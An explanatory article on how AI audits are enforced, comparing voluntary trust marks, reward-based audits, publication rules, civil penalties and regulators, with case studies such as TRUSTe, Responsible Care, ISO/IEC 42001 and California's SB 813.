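# How AI audits are enforced: from voluntary trust marks to regulators that can impose fines

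## What does it mean to enforce an AI audit?

An AI audit is an independent check of an AI system, or of the company that builds or uses it, against expectations written beforehand. Auditors have looked for bias in hiring software, uneven error rates in facial recognition and racial disparities in scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Some laws now require audits. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring tools without a recent bias audit, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028.

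An audit changes a company's behavior only if it has consequences. Enforcing an audit means penalizing a company that avoids it, ignores its findings or misleads the auditor. The severity of the penalty depends on the audit regime, which is the set of rules that determine whom auditors examine, what standard they apply, who sees the result and what happens next. The penalty can be as mild as losing a trust mark or as severe as a regulator taking the company's product off the market.

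### Audits, tests and certificates

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, set four conditions for an audit. Somebody other than the engineers who built the system must carry it out. It must examine a named system, compare that system with stated expectations, and serve accountability, meaning that somebody will use it to reach a judgment with consequences. International standards bodies require less. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a shared vocabulary for checks on products and organizations, an audit means gathering information and judging objectively how far something meets requirements fixed in advance. A company could carry out a faultless audit in that sense and then ignore the report. The first definition is more useful for questions of enforcement because it includes accountability.

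Feeding a thousand applications to a hiring tool and counting how many women and how many men it passes is a test. The count becomes audit evidence once an independent person compares it with a limit and states a conclusion. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) likewise distinguishes safety tests, which produce evidence about what a model does, from audits and certificates, which check a claim or the party making it. In practice, the word "audit" is often used more loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems in the research literature, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that over 66% were concepts or proposals. Ryan Carrier, who heads the audit-certification group ForHumanity, called the reports that hiring-software companies were commissioning "a consulting gig"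 in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

Self-assessment, in which a company audits its own system, is the usual arrangement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* counted 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow an independent third party (some offer a choice). Insiders have an advantage because they can see everything. Amazon, for example, abandoned a hiring algorithm after its own review found discrimination against women, according to *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing trade. But companies seldom publish such reviews, and outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone acted on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also points to a conflict of interest, because the company deciding whether its system is safe enough is also competing to release it, which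 puts pressure on its safety staff to narrow the question or sign off early.

A certificate is one possible result of an audit. ISO/IEC reserves the word "certification" for a third party's statement that something meets requirements, and calls a company's own statement to that effect a "declaration". Through accreditation, an accreditation body attests that the certifier is competent and impartial. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, attests that an organization can run a system of procedures for its AI. Kuch and Kirmes, who work at Germany's accreditation body, write in *AI Certification* that this can help in a tender. However, the certificate does not establish that a particular hiring tool treats women fairly.

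A certificate has legal force only if a law gives it that force, as the EU's AI Act does for some high-risk systems. Where the Act requires a check by a notified body (an outside assessor that a member state has designated), the provider may attach the CE mark, the EU's sign of product conformity, only after the system passes.

### Whose auditor?

Audits are also called first-, second- or third-party, but definitions of these terms vary. For ISO/IEC, the first party is whoever provides the product, together with any consultant it controls. A second party has a user's interest in the product, like a buyer inspecting a supplier, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. AI researchers often follow *Who Audits the Auditors?*, where first-party auditors are the company's staff, second-party auditors are its contractors and third-party auditors have no contract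 with it. Birhane and colleagues call even an outside firm an "internal" auditor if the company hired it.

When HireVue, which sells video-interview software, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it in 2020, the audit was second-party in one scheme and internal in another. Under ISO/IEC's definition it would probably count as third-party, provided that HireVue did not control the work. Illinois's legislators take an approach closer to ISO/IEC's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that their "independent third party" is a firm that the developer retains. A "third-party audit" in a statute may therefore be one that the company pays for, which gives the auditor an incentive to please the company.

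### From standard to consequence

Enforcing an AI audit takes several steps, and it can fail at any of them. Somebody sets a standard, an auditor examines the company against it, reaches a finding and reports it, and somebody with power over the company acts on the report.

An audit can miss a serious problem because its standard doesn't cover it. In 2013 the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 workers. TÜV India had audited the facility, but against a code of conduct that did not cover the building's structure, which is why the audit did not result in legal liability, according to *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023). New York's hiring law also has a narrow standard. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of that law, points out that its audits measure one kind of bias, for race and gender only,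 so an audit could find no bias in a tool that marks down older applicants. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) connects such weak standards with "audit washing", in which an audit lends credibility to an inadequate system.

The audit may also never take place. New York City's law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote a study of the law, said this gives employers "almost unlimited discretion", according to *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (NYSSCPA, the state's accountancy society, 2024).

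The reliability of an audit's findings depends on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels and can rule out serious deception only at the highest. In January 2026, they judged that the best current practice was at level one and that levels three and four were not yet feasible.

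Several auditors objected to how HireVue reported its audit. HireVue (2021) quoted the audit in announcing that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But the report by the auditor, ORCAA (2021), covers only one use case, pre-built assessments for early-career candidates, and HireVue required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see the full report. HireVue replied that the case was representative and overlapped substantially with what most of its candidates go through. That may be so, but The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) quotes Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a bias-monitoring startup, accusing the company of turning careful analysis into marketing. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposes a register of all audit results, comparable to the public database of car crash tests, so that a company's summary is not the only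 version available.

Finally, the recipient of a truthful report may do nothing with it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called DCWP's enforcement of the hiring law "ineffective", citing poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies and a sample of audits from outside academia, and found that only a subset led to the accountability their authors wanted. However, *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) lists some audits that led to real sanctions, including a case in which Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok over its use of children's data. The regulator carried out that investigation and could also impose the fine itself.

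### Avoiding, ignoring, deceiving

A company that skips its audit produces no report, so a regulator has to find out some other way, from complaints, inspections or a list of every company that should have filed. The penalty has to be for the missing audit itself.

When a company leaves a fault reported by an audit unrepaired, the evidence is already documented, but the company may have no duty to act on it. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists the conditions for using a hiring tool in New York: a bias audit within the past year, public information about that audit, and notice to candidates. An employer can meet all three even if the tool scores very badly in the audit. The employer may still be breaking another law. Illinois, for example, has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 1, 2026, whether or not the tool has been audited (Cunningham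 and Witt, 2026).

A company can mislead its auditor, for instance by withholding records or presenting a cleaned-up version of the product, or it can mislead the public about what an honest auditor found. Both are hard to catch because the paperwork looks complete. It is less clear whether Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, misled the public when it advertised a peer-reviewed "third-party audit" that it had funded and that several of its employees had co-written. Researchers protested in an open letter, but the dispute was partly about the meaning of "third-party", which is unsettled.

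Sanctions on the company do not punish an auditor who was careless or too compliant with the client. Individual auditors can instead lose a professional credential, and audit firms can lose their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Neither type of sanction can replace the other, because revoking an auditor's accreditation does not fix a biased tool, and the auditor could still approve the next client improperly if regulators fined only the toolmaker.

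### Five models

Enforcement models differ mainly in how strongly they compel compliance and who has the power to enforce it. The table lists each model separately, but actual laws often combine them.

| Model | Who must take part | Who sees the result | Who can act | Worst consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary trust mark | Nobody; companies apply | The public sees the mark; the company and the certifier see the findings | The certifier | Loss of the mark |
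| Voluntary audit tied to a reward | Nobody, but a company that wants the reward must accept the audit | The buyer, insurer or public body that grants the reward | The same party | Loss of a contract, insurance cover or legal protection |
| Required audit with publication | Every company the law covers | Anyone | Customers, job applicants and the press; a public agency if the audit is missing | Lost reputation and business, plus any penalty for not publishing |
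| Required audit with civil penalties | Every company the law covers | The attorney general or an agency; the public may get a summary | The attorney general or agency, usually in court | A civil penalty |
| Regulator that can inspect, fine and withdraw a product | Every company the law covers | The regulator, which can also gather its own evidence | The regulator, subject to appeal | A fine and removal from the market |

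Tamarind is an invented company whose software screens job applications. An auditor finds that the software passes 30% of men and 18% of women, so women's pass rate is 0.6 times men's. Under the four-fifths rule, a common American yardstick, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

If Tamarind holds only a trust mark, the certifier withdraws it and the badge comes off Tamarind's website, but the tool stays on sale. Applicants probably never hear about the 0.6, and Tamarind can look for a certifier with an easier standard.

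Suppose a city government buys screening software only from vendors with a clean audit. Tamarind can't sell to the city until it repairs its tool. Whether it makes the repair depends on how much the contract is worth, since private clients that don't ask for an audit will keep buying the tool.

Under a publication rule, the company selling the tool must post the 0.6 online, where a rejected applicant or a reporter can find it. The company may lose clients, but posting the figure satisfies the law, however bad the figure is. New York's rule works roughly like this, except that the duty falls on the employers who use the tool, and a city agency can pursue those who skip the audit.

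Under a law with civil penalties, an attorney general can take Tamarind to court if skipping the audit or leaving the bias unrepaired is a violation. The Illinois law on large AI developers, which would not cover a company like Tamarind, sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and private parties cannot sue under it, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. Tamarind's lawyers would consider both the size of a possible penalty and the chance of having to pay it.

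A regulator with full powers doesn't have to wait for the auditor's report. Its inspectors can demand Tamarind's data, rerun the count, impose a fine and order the tool off the market until the numbers improve. This kind of regulator would also be the most likely to discover that Tamarind had shown its auditor a doctored version, because its inspectors routinely look behind the report. But Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Public vs Private Bodies* that auditing advanced AI could require hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU.

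## Can a voluntary trust mark discipline a company?

Companies don't have to apply for a trust mark, and a certifier that catches a holder misbehaving can do little beyond taking the mark away. That can still be a serious threat if customers care about the mark. Economists have worked out when the threat should be strong enough to discipline a company. Researchers have tested two well-known schemes, one for websites and one for chemical companies, and both did badly.

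### When only careful companies want the mark

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. People shopping for a used car can't tell a good one from a bad one, so they offer an average price. Many owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Average quality then falls, which lowers the price and drives more good cars out of the market. Buyers of AI products have much the same problem. An employer can watch a demonstration of Tamarind's hiring software but can't see how thoroughly Tamarind tested it for bias, and a competitor that skipped the testing can charge less.

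In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence showed how better sellers might set themselves apart. In his model, employers can't observe how productive an applicant will be, but they can see a diploma. If studying is easier for productive people, they may find the diploma worth the effort while others don't. The diploma is then informative even if the applicant learned nothing useful at school. A trust mark could work the same way. A company that already tests its systems and keeps good records should pass an audit cheaply, whereas a careless one has to start doing both first, or fake them and risk exposure.

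Suppose the mark is worth V to a careless company, which must spend C to get it and would lose L if the certifier revoked it. If p is the chance of revocation, the company expects to gain V − C − pL. It will decline to seek the mark only if that amount is negative, so p must exceed (V − C)/L.

Suppose the mark brings a vendor $1 million in extra sales. A careless vendor can get it for $0.4 million, including fees, consultants and hasty paperwork, for a gain of $0.6 million. Losing the mark would cost it $2 million in canceled contracts, so the chance of revocation must exceed 30% to deter it from applying. The mark must also remain worthwhile for a careful vendor. If that vendor pays $0.2 million and has a 1% risk of losing the mark by mistake, its expected gain is $0.78 million.

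The 30% threshold assumes that the careless vendor collects the whole $1 million before the certifier catches it. If the certifier acted before the vendor had earned anything from the mark, the threshold would fall to 20%. The size of the loss from revocation matters even more. If few customers notice a revocation, so that it costs the vendor only $0.5 million, applying pays even when revocation is certain, and more inspection won't help.

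The chance of revocation also depends on whether the certifier discovers the problem and is willing to act. If a certifier catches half of its careless clients and revokes the marks of half of those it catches, only 25% of careless clients lose their marks. Certifiers also have a reason not to act, since each revocation loses them a paying client.

If the threat is too weak, careless companies will apply along with careful ones, and they may be the keener applicants because they have more to hide. Economists call this adverse selection. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives a test for it from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. A mark should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy companies are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones:

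P(mark | trustworthy) > P(mark | untrustworthy)

If the inequality runs the other way, a sensible buyer should trust a company less for having the mark.

### From refusal to revocation

A certifier can start by refusing an applicant. In *Understanding the status of your certification*, the British certifier BSI reserves the right to turn away a company that falls short of the standard or might bring BSI into disrepute. Refusal is a mild sanction because customers seldom hear of it, and the company can fix the problem and reapply, or try another certifier.

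Suspension makes a certificate invalid for up to six months. DNV, a Norwegian certifier, may suspend a company that persistently fails to meet the requirements, won't let auditors in on schedule or misuses the mark. It may also act on outside evidence, such as an authority's finding that the company broke a relevant law. The company normally gets ten working days to respond or appeal. During the suspension, it must stop advertising its certification. DNV and the company must tell anyone who asks that the certificate is suspended, but they don't have to announce it.

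If the company doesn't fix the problem in time, DNV withdraws the certificate permanently. In serious cases, it can withdraw the certificate without suspending it first. But DNV can also suspend a company for not paying its fees, so losing a certificate doesn't prove bad conduct.

Suspending or withdrawing a certificate hurts a company only if its customers find out. The IAF, an international association of accreditation bodies, runs a database called CertSearch where buyers can check a supplier's certificate and sign up for alerts if it is suspended, withdrawn or expired. The database is less useful to a reporter or researcher who wants to know how strict a certifier is, because users can't list certificates by certifier, as the small consultancy Tesseract Academy points out in *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026).

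If a company displays a mark that it has lost or never had, the mark's owner can sue for trademark infringement or breach of the certification agreement. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, can also act against false claims of certification. These are the only sanctions under a voluntary scheme that a court will enforce, and a company can avoid them by taking the mark off its website.

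### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold one. CEPA, a policy think tank, calls it "AI's first global trust mark". Companies hire private certification bodies such as BSI, DNV and LRQA to inspect them; ISO doesn't do inspections itself.

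A certified company must assign responsibility for its AI, assess the risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. The auditor checks that this management system exists and that staff use it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding ISO 42001* explains that the standard doesn't regulate what an AI system produces, on the view that many AI failures come from weak oversight or unclear accountability. That view has some merit, but as CEPA notes, the certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

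Tamarind, whose software passes women at 0.6 times the rate of men, might well qualify for a trust mark. The auditor would ask whether Tamarind measures bias, who sees the figure and how the company decides what to do about it. A company with a documented process could pass despite a poor result. Tamarind would be less likely to qualify if the 0.6 ratio appeared to break discrimination law and managers had ignored it, because certifiers check whether a company's processes can keep it within the law.

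The company also chooses how much of its business the certificate covers. The certificate that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, announced in November 2024 covered four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Within that scope, a company draws up a "statement of applicability", which lists the standard's 38 reference controls and gives reasons for leaving any of them out. These exclusions do not appear on the certificate, so Tesseract Academy advises buyers to ask for the statement as well as the certificate number and the date the certifier was accredited for this standard.

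LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* describes how a company gets the certificate, which lasts three years. Auditors first spend about two days reviewing documents and planning. On a later visit, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what the documents promise. They grade each fault. A minor nonconformity is a weakness that hasn't yet done much damage, and the company needs only a plan to correct it. A major nonconformity is a missing or failed part of the system, or something that raises serious doubt about whether the company can meet its commitments or legal duties. LRQA won't approve the company until the company has dealt with every major nonconformity and an auditor has come back to check.

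Surveillance visits follow, and they take about a third as long as the initial audit, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. LRQA normally makes them every six months, while Schellman, an American certifier, describes yearly visits that cover only a sample of the controls. AWS passed its first surveillance visit in November 2025 with no findings.

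A major nonconformity at a surveillance visit is the first step toward losing the certificate. LRQA normally schedules a special visit within three months to check whether the company has fixed the problem. If a certifier then suspended the certificate for the six months that DNV allows, it might not withdraw the certificate until October for a fault found in January. The company could keep advertising its certificate for the first three months, until the suspension. Customers wouldn't know why the certificate was withdrawn, because LRQA keeps its reports confidential from everyone except the accreditation body unless the client agrees to release them.

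Nobody keeps an official count of the certificates. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates of about 350 certified organizations worldwide by mid-2026, but doesn't say who made them. There appears to be no public report of a certifier withdrawing a certificate. This is weak evidence that the holders have behaved well, because certifiers have little reason to publicize withdrawals and the scheme is young. AWS's certificate isn't due for full renewal until late 2027, and certifiers had no rules written specifically for this work until ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006.

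Public registers don't fill the gap. BSI (2025) announced in November 2025 that UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, had accredited it to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. Nine months later, Tesseract Academy searched 9,278 records in UKAS's public register and found no mention of the standard. Nothing suggests that the accreditation isn't genuine, but a buyer could not have confirmed it in the register, the obvious place to look.

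### Schemes that test the product

Singapore's AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, comes closer to examining what an AI system does. It combines a questionnaire about a company's processes with software that tests a model for fairness, robustness and explainability. A company can run the tests itself and show customers the report. A fairness test of a tool like Tamarind's could reveal the 0.6 that an audit of the management system might leave in a file. However, AI Verify sets no pass mark, so there is nothing to revoke, and a company that dislikes its report can keep it private. The engineering association IEEE's CertifAIEd program does award a mark to individual AI systems, after an assessment of their transparency, accountability, bias and privacy.

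South Korea has written voluntary certification into law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science ministry to support private testing and certification schemes, for example by issuing guidelines and helping smaller companies take part. Companies must try to get certified before they offer "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care and hiring. The Act doesn't fine those that fail to, but it directs public bodies to give priority to certified products when they buy high-impact AI. This raises V, the value of the mark in the formula. Companies then lose more if their mark is revoked, but careless companies also have more reason to seek one, so the higher value improves behavior only if certifiers are strict.

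### TRUSTe and the websites it certified

AI marks are too new for anyone to have measured their effect, but privacy seals for websites have a longer history. TRUSTe, the best known, let a site display its seal if the site disclosed how it used personal information and accepted a process for handling complaints. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

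Edelman tested whether the seal identified trustworthy sites. He compared membership lists with data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software visited websites automatically, entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also used virtual computers to install the programs it found and scan for spyware.

Of roughly half a million popular sites, 924 had the TRUSTe seal. By SiteAdvisor's measure, 50 of those (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. TRUSTe failed the Bayesian test because the seal was more common among untrustworthy sites (about 0.38%) than among trustworthy ones (0.17%). The gap remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of domain, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. Edelman reported the same pattern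 in a journal version of the study, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011).

TRUSTe's seal seems to have become less reliable over time. In January 1998 TRUSTe had certified 28 sites, none of them untrustworthy. By January 2006 it had certified 1,554, and 3.4% of them were untrustworthy. Edelman knew only how sites behaved at the end of the period, so he had to assume that they had always behaved that way. He explains the decline by arguing that TRUSTe's founding members were respectable companies hoping to head off regulation. Consumers came to trust the seal because of these members and were slow to notice when less respectable sites began to use it.

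TRUSTe hardly ever revoked a seal. Edelman cites two revocations in ten years. His membership figures imply that untrustworthy sites held the seal for a combined 215 years or so between January 1999 and January 2006. Even if both revocations involved such sites in that period, an untrustworthy site's average risk of losing its seal was just under 1% a year. TRUSTe also received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated Gratis Internet and cleared it. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its own privacy policy.

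TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies or practices first. The second point has some force, because Edelman compared different sites with each other and so can't rule out that some certified sites would have been worse without the seal. TRUSTe's rules also didn't limit how much email a site could send, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking its promises to TRUSTe. Edelman answers that consumers took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. If so, the main fault was that the standard was far weaker than people assumed, and a certificate for AI management carries the same risk.

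The FTC later alleged that TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly member reviews it had promised to conduct between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe also let websites describe it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit business in 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing. The final order, which the FTC (2015) announced after a 5–0 vote, barred the company from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to pay $200,000.

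That works out at less than $200 for each skipped review, whereas Edelman had found that TRUSTe charged members up to $7,999 a year. The order also imposed nothing on the websites that had carried an out-of-date seal. Still, consumer-protection law disciplined TRUSTe when the market hadn't. Companies kept renewing their seals throughout, and it took a federal agency to establish publicly that nobody had been checking many of them.

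### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

In 1989, the American chemical industry's trade association responded to the industry's declining reputation with a voluntary program called Responsible Care. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of the public with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The program was a set of principles and codes containing more than 100 management practices, and the association made it a condition of membership.

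Like ISO/IEC 42001, the codes dealt with procedures. A company had to work on reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Unlike the standard, the program required no outside audit. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox examined the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000.

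King and Lenox had unusually good data, because US law requires factories to report their toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a facility of a given size and industry would normally emit and measured how far each facility was above or below that.

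Members of the program polluted more than comparable companies, and after 1990 they also improved more slowly relative to their sectors. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, this slower improvement was no longer statistically significant, and they warn against concluding that the program made its members worse. But they found no sign that it made them better. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and fell faster after 1990. Members kept improving at their earlier rate while other companies sped up, possibly because the program drew public attention to non-members.

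The study is weaker evidence than it might seem for the claim that dirty companies join voluntary programs for cover, which it is often cited to support. Companies entered Responsible Care by belonging to the trade association, and many presumably belonged before the program existed. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to join after 1990. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more honestly than nonmembers, which would make them look dirtier. The stronger finding is that membership didn't speed up improvement. A company that made no progress kept its membership, so p in the formula was zero.

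In 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Duke University, where Lenox taught, that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the research had a direct role in helping the program "achieve its promise", citing a federal government report.

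### Where voluntary schemes have worked

BBBOnLine, a rival of TRUSTe run by the Better Business Bureau, was harder to get into. An applicant had to belong to a local branch of the bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and follow about three dozen privacy rules. In Edelman's data, only 3 of its 287 certified sites (1%) were untrustworthy, but with so few cases the difference from ordinary sites isn't statistically significant. Edelman writes that the result also holds for complex sites, but his published estimate for them is in the opposite direction. At best, BBBOnLine shows that strict entry rules can keep careless companies out, though its rules also kept out most others. The program had issued only 631 certificates when it closed to new applicants, after struggling with a backlog.

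There is better evidence for ISO 14001, an environmental standard that works much like ISO/IEC 42001. It covers the management system, sets no limit on emissions and relies on outside auditors. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers allowed for past emissions, past legal compliance and the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification. So a certificate for procedures can go along with better results. But the Clean Air Act also subjected these facilities to government inspections and legal limits on emissions, and most companies with an AI certificate face no comparable inspections or limits.

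The American nuclear industry set up the most successful program that King and Lenox discuss, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It awards no public trust mark, but it inspects its members' plants against shared standards. Twice it passed its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. The regulator did its own inspections and ordered one plant to shut down. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied the institute, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox note that the industry had other advantages, including few companies and little competition between them. AI developers compete fiercely, and thousands of companies build products on their models.

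King and Lenox conclude that a voluntary program may need "informed outsiders" who can check what members do and punish those that cheat. They add that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in most industries, because it relied on emissions figures that every factory had to disclose by law. Companies that sell AI hiring tools file no comparable yearly figures on how their products treat applicants, so nobody can yet run the same test on companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

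## Can rewards make companies accept audits that the law does not require?

A trust mark is a modest reward because its value depends on customers who may not notice it. Other parties can offer a company more, such as a government contract, insurance, protection in court or investment. If they offer these only to companies that pass an audit, a company that refuses or fails the audit misses out without anyone having to impose a fine.

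However, a company that refuses an audit can never lose more than the reward. Suppose a city contract would earn Tamarind, the fictional maker of hiring software, $500,000 in profit. The audit costs $100,000, and repairing the tool's bias against women costs $300,000. Tamarind comes out $100,000 ahead, so it accepts the audit and makes the repair. If the repair cost $450,000, Tamarind would lose $50,000 and would do better to give up the contract.

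### Contracts, insurance and investment

A government agency can require bidders to have an audit and, if the contract allows, cancel when a later audit goes badly. California has moved partway toward this. Companies seeking state contracts for AI must now address risks such as bias and civil rights violations, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). But a vendor can address these risks without letting an outsider check its work. South Korea's preference for certified products comes closer to rewarding an audit.

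Procurement rules can't influence a company that doesn't sell to the government, and they have little influence on a supplier that the government can't easily replace. For example, California's agencies use Anthropic's Claude. Few companies make comparable models, so an agency that insisted on an audit Anthropic didn't want would have few other suppliers to choose from.

An insurer has a better reason than most certifiers to want a thorough audit, because it pays the claims if the auditor misses something. After a poor result, it can charge the company more, exclude AI from the policy or decline to renew. If the company lied to get the policy, the insurer may be able to cancel it or refuse a claim, so insurance is one of the few rewards that also penalize deception. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, wrote a standard for AI agents and offers insurance to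 companies that pass an audit against it.

But insurers have little claims history to use in pricing AI risks, and the largest developers can afford many losses themselves. Insurers also care only about harms that lead to claims. A woman whom Tamarind's software rejects will probably never learn why, and if she doesn't sue, the bias costs the insurer nothing.

Investors can make an audit a condition of the next round of funding, and large customers can insist on a right to audit in their contracts. Employers in New York City have a particular reason to insist, because the city's hiring law requires them, not the vendor, to have a recent bias audit. But investors and customers usually keep the results to themselves. Investors also have little leverage over a company with plenty of cash or other willing backers, and they may prefer an early release to a careful one. Large customers likewise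 have little leverage over a supplier they depend on.

### Regulatory markets and the first SB 813

Protection from lawsuits is different because usually only a legislature can offer it. California's attempt grew out of an older idea for using private companies as regulators. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it a "regulatory market". A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, while the government would check the outcomes and revoke the licenses of regulators that fell short.

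Hadfield and Clark wanted to require companies to hire a regulator. California lawmakers had repeatedly proposed compulsory AI audits and then dropped them. They removed audit requirements from SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, and from a law on companion chatbots, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Business groups opposing another bill called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". SB 813 instead proposed voluntary audits, with rewards for companies that accepted them.

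SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists should keep patient records (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). In March, Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text with a proposal for the attorney general to designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", which later drafts renamed independent verification organizations (IVOs). These organizations would certify AI models and applications whose developers took "heightened care" to prevent injury and property damage.

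If a certified product injured somebody, the developer could use the certificate as a defense in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct. A certifier could withdraw this protection by decertifying the product. The attorney general could revoke the certifier's designation, for example if a product it had certified caused significant harm.

### Would legal protection make AI safer?

The argument for such a defense has five steps:

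1. Developers fear lawsuits enough to pay for protection from them.
2. Courts judge a developer's care only after somebody is hurt, and developers can't predict what a jury will consider reasonable.
3. Expert certifiers can check for care beforehand and update their standards faster than a legislature can.
4. Certifiers will refuse careless developers.
5. Developers will therefore take more care to earn the certificate than they would have taken out of fear of lawsuits alone.

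The first premise holds only for some companies. A startup with few assets has little to lose in court, and a developer doesn't fear lawsuits over harms that victims can't trace to it. The defense would also have covered only personal injury and property damage, so it would have helped Tamarind little, since its main worry is a discrimination claim.

The second and third premises are plausible, but they leave out what lawsuits already do. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis written for the bill's first hearing, argues that the risk of being sued makes companies careful and that damages compensate their victims, benefits that a complete defense would remove.

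The argument depends most on its fourth premise. A company whose AI sets drug doses in hospitals might have a 2% chance each year of an error that would cost patients $50 million, which is an expected harm of $1 million. Extra testing would cost $600,000 and cut the chance to 0.5%, reducing the expected harm to $250,000. If the company has to pay for the harm it causes, testing lowers its total expected cost from $1 million to $850,000, so it will test.

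Now suppose the company can get a complete defense by buying a $200,000 audit that does not examine the testing. It will buy the audit and skip the tests. The company saves $650,000, while the expected harm to patients rises from $250,000 to $1 million, and patients can recover none of it. The main objection to the bill is that a shallow audit would give companies broad protection from liability.

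A strict certifier would insist on the tests. The company would still accept, because the testing and audit would cost $800,000 together, which is less than $850,000. But patients would be no safer than under ordinary liability, and they would bear the remaining harm themselves. The certificate makes people safer only if certifiers demand more care than the threat of lawsuits already produces.

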